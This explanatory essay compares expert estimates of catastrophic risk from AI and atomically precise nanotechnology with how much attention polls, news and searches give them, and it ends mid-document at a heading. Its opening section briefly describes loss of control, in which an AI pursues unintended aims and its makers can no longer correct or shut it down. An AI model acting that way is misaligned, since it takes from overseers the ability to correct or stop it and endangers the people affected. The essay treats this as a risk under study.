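# AI and nanotechnology risks: how serious people say they are, and how much they are discussed

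## The two technologies, what experts say is at stake, and how attention is measured

Some researchers think advanced forms of artificial intelligence (AI) and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, could kill billions of people. AI is already in daily use across the world, while the kind of nanotechnology that worries these researchers is still only a proposal. Neither danger now gets as much discussion as that judgement might suggest. Few people mention AI when pollsters ask them to name their country's main problem, and the gravest nanotechnology scenarios, which were publicized for a time in the early 2000s, have since largely dropped out of public debate. Here, "the gap" means the difference between how serious people say a risk is and how much attention it gets. Its size depends on which dangers one considers, whose estimates one accepts, and what one counts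 as attention.

### What could go wrong with AI

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes two broad paths to catastrophe that experts have in mind. The first is misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to write malware, design a pathogen or steer a weapon. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend, and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. Other worries are social and economic, such as lost jobs, faked videos, and a few companies or governments gaining power over everyone else. These harms can happen without a terrorist or an AI system that is out of control, and some of them have begun.

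The categories overlap. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, divided the field into 24 risks. They filed a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it depends on a human using the AI, and under dangerous capabilities if it could equally come from misuse, an accident or an AI whose goals conflict with human ones. They concede that an AI helping someone to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

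Loss of control over AI was a philosophical concern in 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early example of it. Someone asks a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), the source of the example, also defined an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. By July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of a real risk that AI capabilities will outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. In September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026),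 in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

### Two meanings of nanotechnology

Nanomaterials have engineered features of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and manufacturers already use them in products such as sunscreens. They raise concerns about toxicity, because particles so small may get into lungs, cells or rivers and do damage there. This could harm the people exposed, but chemical regulators routinely deal with this kind of harm.

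Atomically precise manufacturing, also called molecular manufacturing, is a separate technology, proposed but not yet built, for assembling large objects atom by atom. The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea in the 1980s. Very small machines would join molecules mechanically, many times a second, and pass the pieces to larger machines, until the system produced finished goods cheaply and in large quantities. The system might also make copies of itself.

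The main fear about such a technology is that people would use it to make weapons. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that a nanotechnological weapons programme, unlike a nuclear one, would not need rare isotopes or large plants that outsiders can spot. He also thought a destructive device would be easier to develop than a defence against it, and he cited the argument that two rival states with the technology would each have strong reasons to build up arms without limit and to strike first. As a starting point for discussion, he listed ways in which humanity might come to a sudden end. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after nuclear war and the possibility that the universe is a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down.

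Grey goo, the best-known scenario, ranked lower still. In the usual version, self-replicating nanomachines accidentally consume the living world. Bostrom was less concerned about this than about malice because engineers have many ways to prevent it. They could avoid self-replication altogether, make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, or keep them in sealed containers. But he cautioned that armies in a hurry may not take these precautions.

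So the word "nanotechnology" covers questions about both sunscreen and the end of the world, and people polled about it will probably be thinking of sunscreen when they answer.

Scientists disagree about whether anyone could build Drexler's machines. Drexler worked out designs for them in his book *Nanosystems* (1992) and has a good argument from biology. The ribosome, which makes proteins in living cells, is itself a molecular machine that joins small molecules into products with every atom in its place. The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry. In 2001 Smalley objected that a machine placing single atoms would need fingers, and that fingers made of atoms would be too fat for the space available and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler replied that ribosomes and enzymes work without fingers. Smalley answered that they work in water, which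 limits what they can make.

The two men never settled their disagreement. Ribosomes show that one kind of molecular assembly is possible, but they are poor evidence for the machines in the alarming scenarios, which would have to be stiff and fast, work in a vacuum, and make almost anything at low cost. Still, nobody has shown that such machines are impossible. Practical progress has been slow. Researchers first moved single atoms with a microscope's probe in 1989, and the technique has not come much closer to manufacturing since. Work on proteins and on structures built from DNA may be a better route, but most of the people doing it have other aims.

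### The 2008 survey

In one survey, the same people were asked about both technologies in the same terms. In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and the organisers asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published the median answers, meaning the middle ones when all are ranked by size, in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. Part of their table follows, with an added last column that is explained below.

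| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Expected deaths, at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 385 million |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 335 million |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 214 million |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 157 million |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 53 million |
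| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 39 million |

Expected deaths are the deaths in each possible outcome multiplied by its chance, all added up. The world then held about 6.7 billion people. For nanotech weapons, the 25% chance of at least a million dead includes the worse cases, so one subtracts. That leaves 15% for a toll between a million and a billion, 5% for a billion or more short of extinction, and 5% for extinction. With each band counted at its minimum:

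0.15 × 1 million + 0.05 × 1 billion + 0.05 × 6.7 billion ≈ 385 million.

For AI the middle band is empty, since the medians for a billion dead and for extinction are both 5%:

0.05 × 1 million + 0 × 1 billion + 0.05 × 6.7 billion ≈ 335 million.

Nearly all of each total comes from the 5% chance of extinction, and the totals differ only by the 50 million expected deaths from nanotechnology's middle band. That difference is unreliable. The median for a billion dead and the median for extinction may come from two different people, so the gap between them may not reflect what any respondent believed. Expected deaths should also be calculated from the mean answer, which is far above the median when a minority give very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that AI researchers in a later survey gave a median of 5% for extinction or something equally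 permanent, but a mean of 16.2%. Using that mean instead of the median would more than triple the expected loss. If the 2008 totals had been calculated from means, AI's might well have been higher than nanotechnology's.

The sample is also a problem, because people who travel to a conference on global catastrophes are likely to take them seriously. Sandberg and Bostrom did not say how many people answered. They left out blank answers, though some of the blanks may have meant zero, and they told readers to take the results with a grain of salt. In their full table, the median chance of extinction from all wars together was 4%, less than the 5% for nanotech weapons alone. This is not quite a contradiction, since someone might use such weapons outside a war, but it suggests that people answered each question without comparing it with the others.

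The 5% estimate for nanotech weapons also depends on whether atomically precise manufacturing is possible, which is disputed. For example, a respondent might give a 50% chance that it is possible, and a 50% chance that someone would build it by 2100 if it is. To reach 5% overall, that respondent would have to think extinction 20% likely once the technology existed. Someone who doubted the chemistry could agree about the danger of the weapons and still give an estimate near zero.

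### Newer estimates for AI

Few people have published numerical estimates of the risk from nanotechnology, while new estimates for AI keep appearing. The AI estimates range from a small fraction of one percent to near certainty, and much of that range comes from differences in the questions asked.

The most recent forecasts, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from a panel that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues set up with 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In May and June 2026, the organisers asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Slow progress means that AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, while rapid progress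 means that it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work by then. In the rapid case, the median expert also attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI.

The same panel's estimates depended heavily on the severity of the event. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The estimates for the loss of a tenth of humanity by the same year were 1% in the slow case and 5% in the rapid case. The organisers also asked members of the public about the smaller event. Their median estimate was 35%, so the experts were more alarmed on this question.

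Saeri and colleagues reported estimates that look far higher. Late in 2025 they surveyed 272 experts in three anonymous rounds, in which the experts could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, including 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. But the study counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to institutions as a catastrophe. A million deaths is far fewer than a tenth of humanity, which is more than 800 million people, so an expert could consistently hold both sets of views. A headline saying that experts see a one-in-five chance of AI catastrophe should include the study's definition of catastrophe.

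Whether to ask experts for probabilities at all is disputed. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate of the chance of extinction, or similarly permanent disempowerment, was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. Seventy percent wanted society to give more priority to research on AI safety. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined to answer them. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such questions promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

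O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, share the complaint but used a different method. In the summer of 2024 they asked researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, and 7.1% named jobs. They conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology and that talk of extinction crowds out discussion of harms people already care about.

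AI Impacts, the research group that ran the 2023 survey, has a fair reply to criticism of its method. Its *FAQ* gives a response rate of 15%, compared with 4% for O'Donovan's survey. The invitation did not mention risk. Researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so people already strongly worried about AI cannot have produced that result.

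I would be a mistake, in any case, to treat the two surveys as rivals.

Experts gave extinction much more weight when Grace and colleagues asked how serious a named danger is than when O'Donovan and colleagues asked what comes to mind first. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fake news, so the gap between seriousness and attention exists among experts too.

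Some of the disagreement remains even when the questions are carefully worded. In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later project that brought together 22 people who disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Individual estimates vary even more. Scribner lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, who called all such numbers "a wild guess". Some of these people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean a collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

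### Five ways to count attention

Attention seems easier to measure than risk because it has already happened. The usual measures are scholarly papers, news coverage, internet searches, salience in polls, and everyday conversation. These cover different people and different activities.

Bostrom supplied the most quoted example of the first in August 2012, when he searched Scopus, a large database of academic literature, for "dung beetle", "snowboarding", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". "Human extinction" returned the fewest results. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in *Global Policy* in 2013, Bostrom (2012) called it striking that scholars had given the subject so little attention compared with less important ones. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* called the comparison "amusingly wrong-headed", arguing that somebody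 will make a life's work of any topic that exists.

That objection somewhat misses the point, since Bostrom could have made his case without objecting to research on beetles. The bigger problem is that the search can miss relevant work. A physicist who models nuclear winter or an epidemiologist who studies pandemics may never write the words "human extinction", and Bostrom himself says in a footnote that a great deal of literature bears on individual existential risks. Beetle research also has an established discipline, with specimens, methods and journals, whereas Bostrom thought the largest existential risks were poorly suited to off-the-shelf research methods. The count is therefore decent evidence that few scholars in 2012 studied human extinction as a subject in its own right, but it doesn't measure how much work they had done on its possible causes or what the public was discussing.

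Measuring news coverage by keyword has the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers count the articles that contain certain words or, better, calculate those articles' share of everything an outlet published. But a story about an AI company's stock price contains the word "AI" and has nothing to do with risk. Researchers also have to decide whether a story about job losses counts as coverage of risk, and that decision can change the result severalfold.

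Searches better reflect what people want to know when nobody is prompting them. Google's public tool, Google Trends, scales each series so that its highest point is 100, rather than giving counts. This makes it useful for tracking how interest in a subject rises and falls, but of little use for estimating how many people cared. It also does not show why people searched, since someone who types in "AI risk" may be frightened or may be writing an essay.

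Salience is how high an issue comes when people rank or name the problems that matter to them. The standard measure is the most-important-problem question, which asks people to name the country's main problem in their own words. Concern is how worried people say they are when a poll asks about a named risk. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) puts the share who think so at 64%, but the same people can be just as worried about prices, crime and the climate. Naming the main problem forces them to choose, so an issue can lose salience just because another gets worse.

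Everyday conversation is the hardest to observe. Pollsters mostly ask people how often they discuss a subject with family or friends, which people remember badly. Social media posts are easier to collect but come disproportionately from people who like to post. The AI Impacts survey includes a limited measure of conversation among researchers. It asked how much thought they had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and one possible answer was "a little", defined as the subject having come up in conversation a few times. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, that it had been a particular interest of theirs.

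### What would proportionate attention be?

These measures of attention cannot be added together because they use different units: a number of papers, a share of articles, an index, a percentage of respondents and a frequency. Seriousness is given as a probability of disaster, and there is no way to calculate how many newspaper stories a 10% chance of catastrophe should get. The gap between seriousness and attention therefore has no single unit. But one can compare ranks, to see whether a risk near the top for seriousness is near the bottom for attention, or follow one measure over time to see whether it changes when expert opinion does.

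Calling the gap too wide also implies that attention should be proportional to something. Probability is one candidate, but it gives odd results on its own. Respondents to the 2008 survey rated a natural pandemic that kills a million people six times as likely as an AI disaster on that scale, but their estimates implied about six times as many expected deaths from AI as from natural pandemics. The same answers could therefore justify ranking either risk first, depending on the measure used.

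Severity alone is no better, because existential risks outweigh everything else. Bostrom estimated that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, at least 10 million billion people could live in that time. By that estimate, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Counting future people this way gives a strong argument for research and precaution, but it would be a poor guide for an editor because it would leave no room for other topics.

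Multiplying the two gives expected harm, which is closer to ordinary practice. Saeri and colleagues cite the international risk-management standard ISO 31000, which advises organisations to put effort into reducing risks in proportion to the harm they expect. Public discussion is a different kind of effort, though, because the first hundred articles on a danger may do far more good than the next thousand. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study also judged the public to be among the most vulnerable to AI risks but laid most of the responsibility on AI developers, governments and regulators, so public discussion reduces the danger mainly if it influences those who can act.

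That suggests a third standard, based on what discussion can change. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if our actions can make it much more or less likely. By this test AI deserves more public attention today, even if one accepts the 2008 figures and ranks nanotechnology first. Companies are building AI systems now, and governments are deciding what to require of them. Voters and legislators have very little to decide about atomically precise manufacturing, and for now there may be little use in attention beyond that of a few specialists watching for signs of progress.

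## What people say about AI risk in polls, and where they rank it among other problems

In September 2026, nearly three-quarters of Americans said they were worried that AI could threaten human survival, and about one in a hundred named technology as the country's main problem. The first figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the second from Gallup's monthly series. Both pollsters call randomly generated phone numbers, so they are unlikely to have reached very different kinds of people, but they asked very different questions.

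### Two questions from September 2026

Quinnipiac's interviewers asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent said they were very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned and 11% not at all. The interviewer brings up the danger, so respondents only have to say how much it worries them. Because the question says "could potentially", even someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred can honestly answer "somewhat concerned". In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, a comparison of surveys for the website Our World in Data, Roser (2026) takes the 73% who were very or somewhat concerned to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. That seems right if small risks count.

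When Quinnipiac made respondents choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing it. Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. Given four options on pace, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published earlier the same month, reported a similar preference for slowing development over stopping it.

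Gallup (2026) asks an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", and sorts the answers into more than forty categories. Some people name several problems, so the September percentages add up to 133. Thirty percent named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living, 11% the economy in general and 10% immigration. The closest category to AI, "Advancement of computers/technology", got 1%.

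This category is an imperfect proxy for concern about AI, since it can overcount or undercount it. Someone who complains about phones or social media may well be included, while a parent who says there will be no jobs left for the children may count under "Unemployment/Jobs", even if AI is the reason. Worries about electricity could count under the cost of living. That would matter, because in a poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% picked higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 24% picked blackouts, against 21% for job losses.

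In September, 1% of answers fell under unemployment and jobs, and 5% under "other non-economic" problems. If all of these answers, and all those in the technology category, had been about AI, the total would still be only about 7%. That is a rough upper limit, and the true figure is surely much lower. A few more answers about AI could have been counted under the cost of living or inequality, but many would have to be miscoded for AI to rank among the country's leading problems.

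The timing also differed slightly. Gallup began its interviews on September 1, and Quinnipiac released its results on September 30, after what it called "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Some of Gallup's respondents had probably not heard those warnings yet.

### People who expect extinction and still rank other issues higher

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. The magazine asked the same voters about extinction and about their top issues, so the poll shows how much the two groups overlap, which separate polls could not. Twenty-seven percent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. Twenty-five percent said extinction was likely but did not list AI as a top issue.

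These three numbers are enough to work out how much the belief affects the ranking. If 27% think extinction likely and 25% think so without ranking AI highly, the remaining 2% of voters did both:

27% − 25% = 2%, and 2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7% of those who think extinction likely.

Everyone else makes up 73% of the sample. Of the 6% who ranked AI highly, 4% must come from this group:

6% − 2% = 4%, and 4 ÷ 73 ≈ 5.5% of everybody else.

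About 7% of voters who think AI will probably kill everyone put AI in their top two issues, compared with 5% or 6% of other voters. That belief seems to make hardly any difference to whether a voter calls AI a top issue.

However, the 2% is a small difference between two rounded numbers and represents only about 60 people. If each published figure could be off by half a point, the true overlap might be 1% to 3% of voters. The share who rank AI highly would then be between 4% and 11% among believers, and between about 3% and 7% among everyone else. Believers might therefore be no more likely than others to rank AI highly, or they might be three times as likely. In either case, around nine in ten believers put two other issues first.

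The headline's conclusion that these voters don't care goes too far, because a person who could pick only two issues and chose the cost of living and health care may rank AI third. It is also not certain what people mean by "likely" in a survey. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of such an outcome at no more than 10%, and it would be odd if a quarter of voters had thought the matter through and arrived at a much higher number.

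Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger will stay theoretical to people until they see AI's effects in their own lives. The same poll gives some support for this. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

### How the format changes the answer

Health care shows how much a problem's ranking depends on how a poll asks the question and groups the answers. In December 2025, AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), from a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's NORC, asked 1,146 adults to list up to five problems they wanted the government to work on. Forty-one percent mentioned at least one health care issue. A month later, Gallup asked for the country's most important problem, and 5% said health care. The AP-NORC figure was higher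 because people could name more problems and because AP-NORC combined several health issues into one total.

Even when people could name five issues, AI did not make AP-NORC's list of the ten most common specific issues. Taxes came last on that list at 13%, so AI could still have done much better than in Gallup's poll. Technology got less than half a percent in Gallup's January poll. If it had gained as much from the extra answers as health care did, it would have reached about 4% at most.

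Some pollsters offer a fixed list instead. This reminds people of issues they might not have thought of, which should make them more likely to pick AI. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked 1,012 likely voters to choose the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck from March with surveys going back to December, ranked 39 issues by importance to voters. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that the British firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their top concerns for the next five years.

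| Poll | How people answered | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2026 | Named the main problem in their own words | 1% (technology) |
| AP-NORC, December 2025 | Named up to five problems in their own words | Below the top ten, so 13% at most |
| Echelon Insights, June 2026 | Chose a first and second issue from a list of 16 | 1% first, 3% second |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Gave their two top issues | 6% |
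| Blue Rose Research, early 2026 | Ranking of 39 issues by importance | 29th |
| Public First, 2026, 15 countries | Ranked top concerns for the next five years | Just over a third |

Including AI in the list of options did not raise its share much. Echelon's 4% for first and second choices combined is close to The Argument's 6%, and far behind the 46% who chose the cost of living. Yet in the same Echelon poll, 62% said they would oppose an AI data centre in their community, 44% of them strongly. A nuclear power plant drew less opposition. Many of these people evidently have firm views about AI but don't think it is one of the country's two biggest issues.

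AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in Blue Rose's poll, ahead of guns, climate change and abortion. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported the same result by saying that AI is a bigger election issue than those three. A rank means little without knowing what else is on the list, and long lists tend to divide up big subjects. This one had separate entries for gas prices and child care, so economic worries could take up several of the places above AI.

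Public First's result, which put AI ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries, can be reconciled with the other polls because its question was different. People could name more than one top concern, so a third of them could choose AI even if it was nobody's first choice. The question also covered the next five years, while Gallup asks about "today", and most people expect AI to matter more later. An American who is mainly worried about rent this month but expects AI to be a serious problem by 2031 could sincerely give answers that fit the results of all six polls.

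The format of a question affects how much concern a poll finds, too. When Pew Research Center asks whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI, it lets them say that they feel both equally, and Roser reports that 37% did so in June 2026. Without that option, many of them would have had to choose one or the other. In a spring survey, YouGov (2026) let people tick as many feelings as they liked, and more ticked "cautious" (54%), which is compatible with using AI every day, than "concerned" (47%).

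Blue Rose offers a more troubling example. It asked people whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about the long-term impact of AI on society as a whole, and pessimists led by 39% to 18%. But optimists led by 44% to 41% when it asked about the future development of AI. Some people may have thought the second question was about whether the technology will improve, which it very likely will. A pollster who wanted to promote either view could publish only the result that supported it.

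Answers also depend on who is said to be at risk. In October 2025 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults and found that 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American. The two phrases describe much the same people, so the difference probably comes from what respondents imagine. "Society" brings to mind elections, the job market and perhaps the survival of the species.

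### Other countries

Most of the detailed polling is American, and Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. In Public First's survey of 15 countries, the United States and Canada had the highest net share of people who expected AI to make society worse, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigerians were the most hopeful, followed by the Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians. Zhang and Johnson link the optimism to hopes for economic growth, and the pessimism in rich countries to fears for office jobs and entry-level work. Many respondents across the 15 countries also described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety, so that fear is not limited to English-speaking countries.

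For open-ended questions, the best international evidence is Gallup's survey of 107 countries, conducted between March and October 2025 with about 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) lists the economy, work, governance and safety as people's top concerns. Americans put politics first, as did people in only eight other countries, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). American concern about politics therefore only partly explains AI's low rank, because AI also ranks low in countries where people worry more about wages or crime.

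The gap between how serious people say AI risk is and where they rank it among other problems is probably different in places like Nigeria. If people there expect AI to do more good than harm, that would explain a low rank for AI among the country's problems.

### The trend through 2026

It is hard to tell whether concern about AI is rising because, according to Our World in Data, most surveys give only a snapshot and long-run, comparable opinion data is rare. The safest comparisons are between answers to the same question from the same pollster, and these point to a clear rise in worry about jobs.

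The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, the share who thought AI would cut the number of American jobs over ten years rose from 73% to 79% in a year, and from 62% to 75% among people aged 18 to 29 (Gallup, 2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also reports growing concern in that age group.

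Fewer people fear for their own jobs, but that fear has grown too. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried in 2026 that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from the year before. That is about a third of the share who expect AI to reduce jobs in general. In a May poll by YouGov (2026), Americans divided almost evenly between being very, somewhat, slightly and not at all worried about the jobs their families depend on. If most people think AI will take somebody else's job, that may be one reason they do not name it as the main problem.

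Public attitudes toward AI had already worsened before 2026. In 2021, about twice as many of Pew's respondents were more concerned than excited about AI as were more excited than concerned. By June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited, a ratio of more than five to one, although Pew had changed its description of AI in the meantime. Some measures hardly moved during 2026. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected it to do more good than harm. In September, despite the summer's news, the figures were 53% and 34%.

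Other results are weaker evidence of a rise in concern. In a Fox News poll in January, 59% thought AI was moving too quickly, compared with 64% in a late September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Two pollsters with different samples can easily differ by five points even if opinion hasn't changed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title, and reports a wide gap between the parties in how many people call the risks very serious. Concern about AI's effect on the environment also grew over the year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

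Public opinion of AI had not recovered by the autumn. When Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post between 9 and 13 October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

Salience has changed much less. In Gallup (2026), technology stayed at 1% or below in every month from November 2025 to September 2026. It reached 1% in both August and September after three months below half a percent. In July the category contained the equivalent of about three people out of 1,200. The increase may not be the start of a rise, because it is about as large as the sampling error for a share that small, roughly 0.8 points either way.

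Blue Rose found that AI had risen in importance over the previous year more than any of the other 38 issues. This is compatible with Gallup's flat trend, because an issue can climb from the bottom of a long list to 29th place without becoming anyone's main problem. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) found that voters wanted to hear about the economy in the midterm campaign more than any other issue, by a wide margin.

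The salience of an issue can change quickly after a major event, as it did with abortion. AP-NORC found that 2% of Americans named abortion among the most important problems in 2020. The figure was 16% in December 2024, after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, and it fell to 4% a year later. Jain compares AI to abortion, and says polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular but gave little idea of how much it would hurt Republicans. If AI follows the same course, the ranking polls of 2026 will be a poor guide to how voters behave after a disaster or a wave of layoffs, and perhaps also to how long their interest lasts.

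### Is the gap real?

A sceptic could say that polling methods produce much of the gap. People tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them, they give opinions on subjects they have barely considered, and many polls rely on volunteers. All three happen, but they distort the results to different degrees.

There is good evidence that naming a danger inflates worry about it. When Blue Rose asked people how concerned they were that they or someone in their family would lose a job in the next year, 52% were concerned. When it asked about losing a job in the next year because of AI, 56% were. The second figure should not be higher, since anyone who loses a job to AI has lost a job, but the mention of AI gave people something vivid to picture. This four-point effect is modest. Answers differ more when a question asks for a stronger belief. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were at least somewhat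 concerned about human survival, but only 27% told The Argument that extinction was likely. The share of Americans who really expect a catastrophe is probably closer to 27% than to 73%, and may be lower still.

A tendency to agree cannot explain the answers to balanced questions, which give respondents no statement to agree with. When Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more harm than good or more good than harm in daily life, "more harm" leads by 19 points. Echelon asked about humanity instead and found a smaller gap, with 43% answering harmful, 36% helpful and 20% unsure.

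The criticism that people's opinions are weak is harder to answer. People are optimistic or pessimistic depending on whether the question says "impact" or "development", so they have not made up their minds. Jerusalem Demsas, the editor of The Argument, says that opinion on AI is still forming and that nothing about it is stable. Quinnipiac's figures were steady between March and September, but this is only weak evidence against her view, because a total can stay the same while many individuals change their answers in opposite directions. Echelon's question about data centres is better evidence that some opinions are stable. Opposition to an AI data centre nearby went from 62% to 58% after respondents had considered a series of claims for and against. People seem to have firmer opinions about a nearby data centre than about the future of humanity.

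Some polls use a probability sample, drawn at random from the population, and others use an opt-in panel that anyone may join. YouGov (2026) selects respondents from an opt-in panel to be representative. Roser left out all opt-in polls and gives an example of how they can mislead. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3% did.

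Roser then compared five probability samples, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Ipsos and the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. Their questions differed considerably. Pew asked about concern and excitement, for instance, while the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked whether AI's impact on the country over ten years would be positive or negative. More people were negative than positive in all five. Because the questions varied so much and the respondents were selected at random rather than volunteering, it is very unlikely that the public's unease is a product of how the polls were conducted.

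The polls agree on the direction of opinion, but this agreement shows little about how strongly people hold their views or how serious they think the danger is. None of the five questions was about extinction, and Roser takes the figure on human survival from a separate Quinnipiac poll. People selected at random may also decline to take part. The cumulative response rate for AP-NORC's survey of priorities was 2.6%, and weighting can correct for age or education but not for whatever makes someone willing to answer surveys.

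Opt-in panels cannot explain the gap between high concern and low salience, because Quinnipiac found the high concern, and Gallup the low salience, by dialling random numbers.

The 72-point gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and Gallup's 1% is close to meaningless. Every danger could get 73% on a question like Quinnipiac's, whereas Gallup's respondents give about 1.3 answers each, spread across more than forty categories. If all Americans thought AI was the second most important problem, and each named only the most important one, AI would get 0% in Gallup's poll.

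A fairer comparison is with other grave dangers, and at least one shows the same pattern. In YouGov's July 2026 poll, 85% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about North Korea having nuclear weapons, and 82% about Iran having them. In Gallup's poll the same month, 1% named national security as the main problem, 3% named war in the Middle East, and North Korea did not appear in the table. Hardly anyone would doubt that Americans' worry about North Korean bombs is sincere. They believe the danger is serious and think of it when somebody mentions it, but on an ordinary day the government and the price of food bother them more.

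## How much AI risk is reported, searched for and talked about

Most people take the danger from AI seriously when someone mentions it, so it matters how often it comes up. Much of the daily news about AI has nothing to do with risk. Estimating how much coverage the most serious risks get requires counting the stories about AI, finding the share that report some harm, and then finding how many of those are about a catastrophe.

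### The surge after ChatGPT

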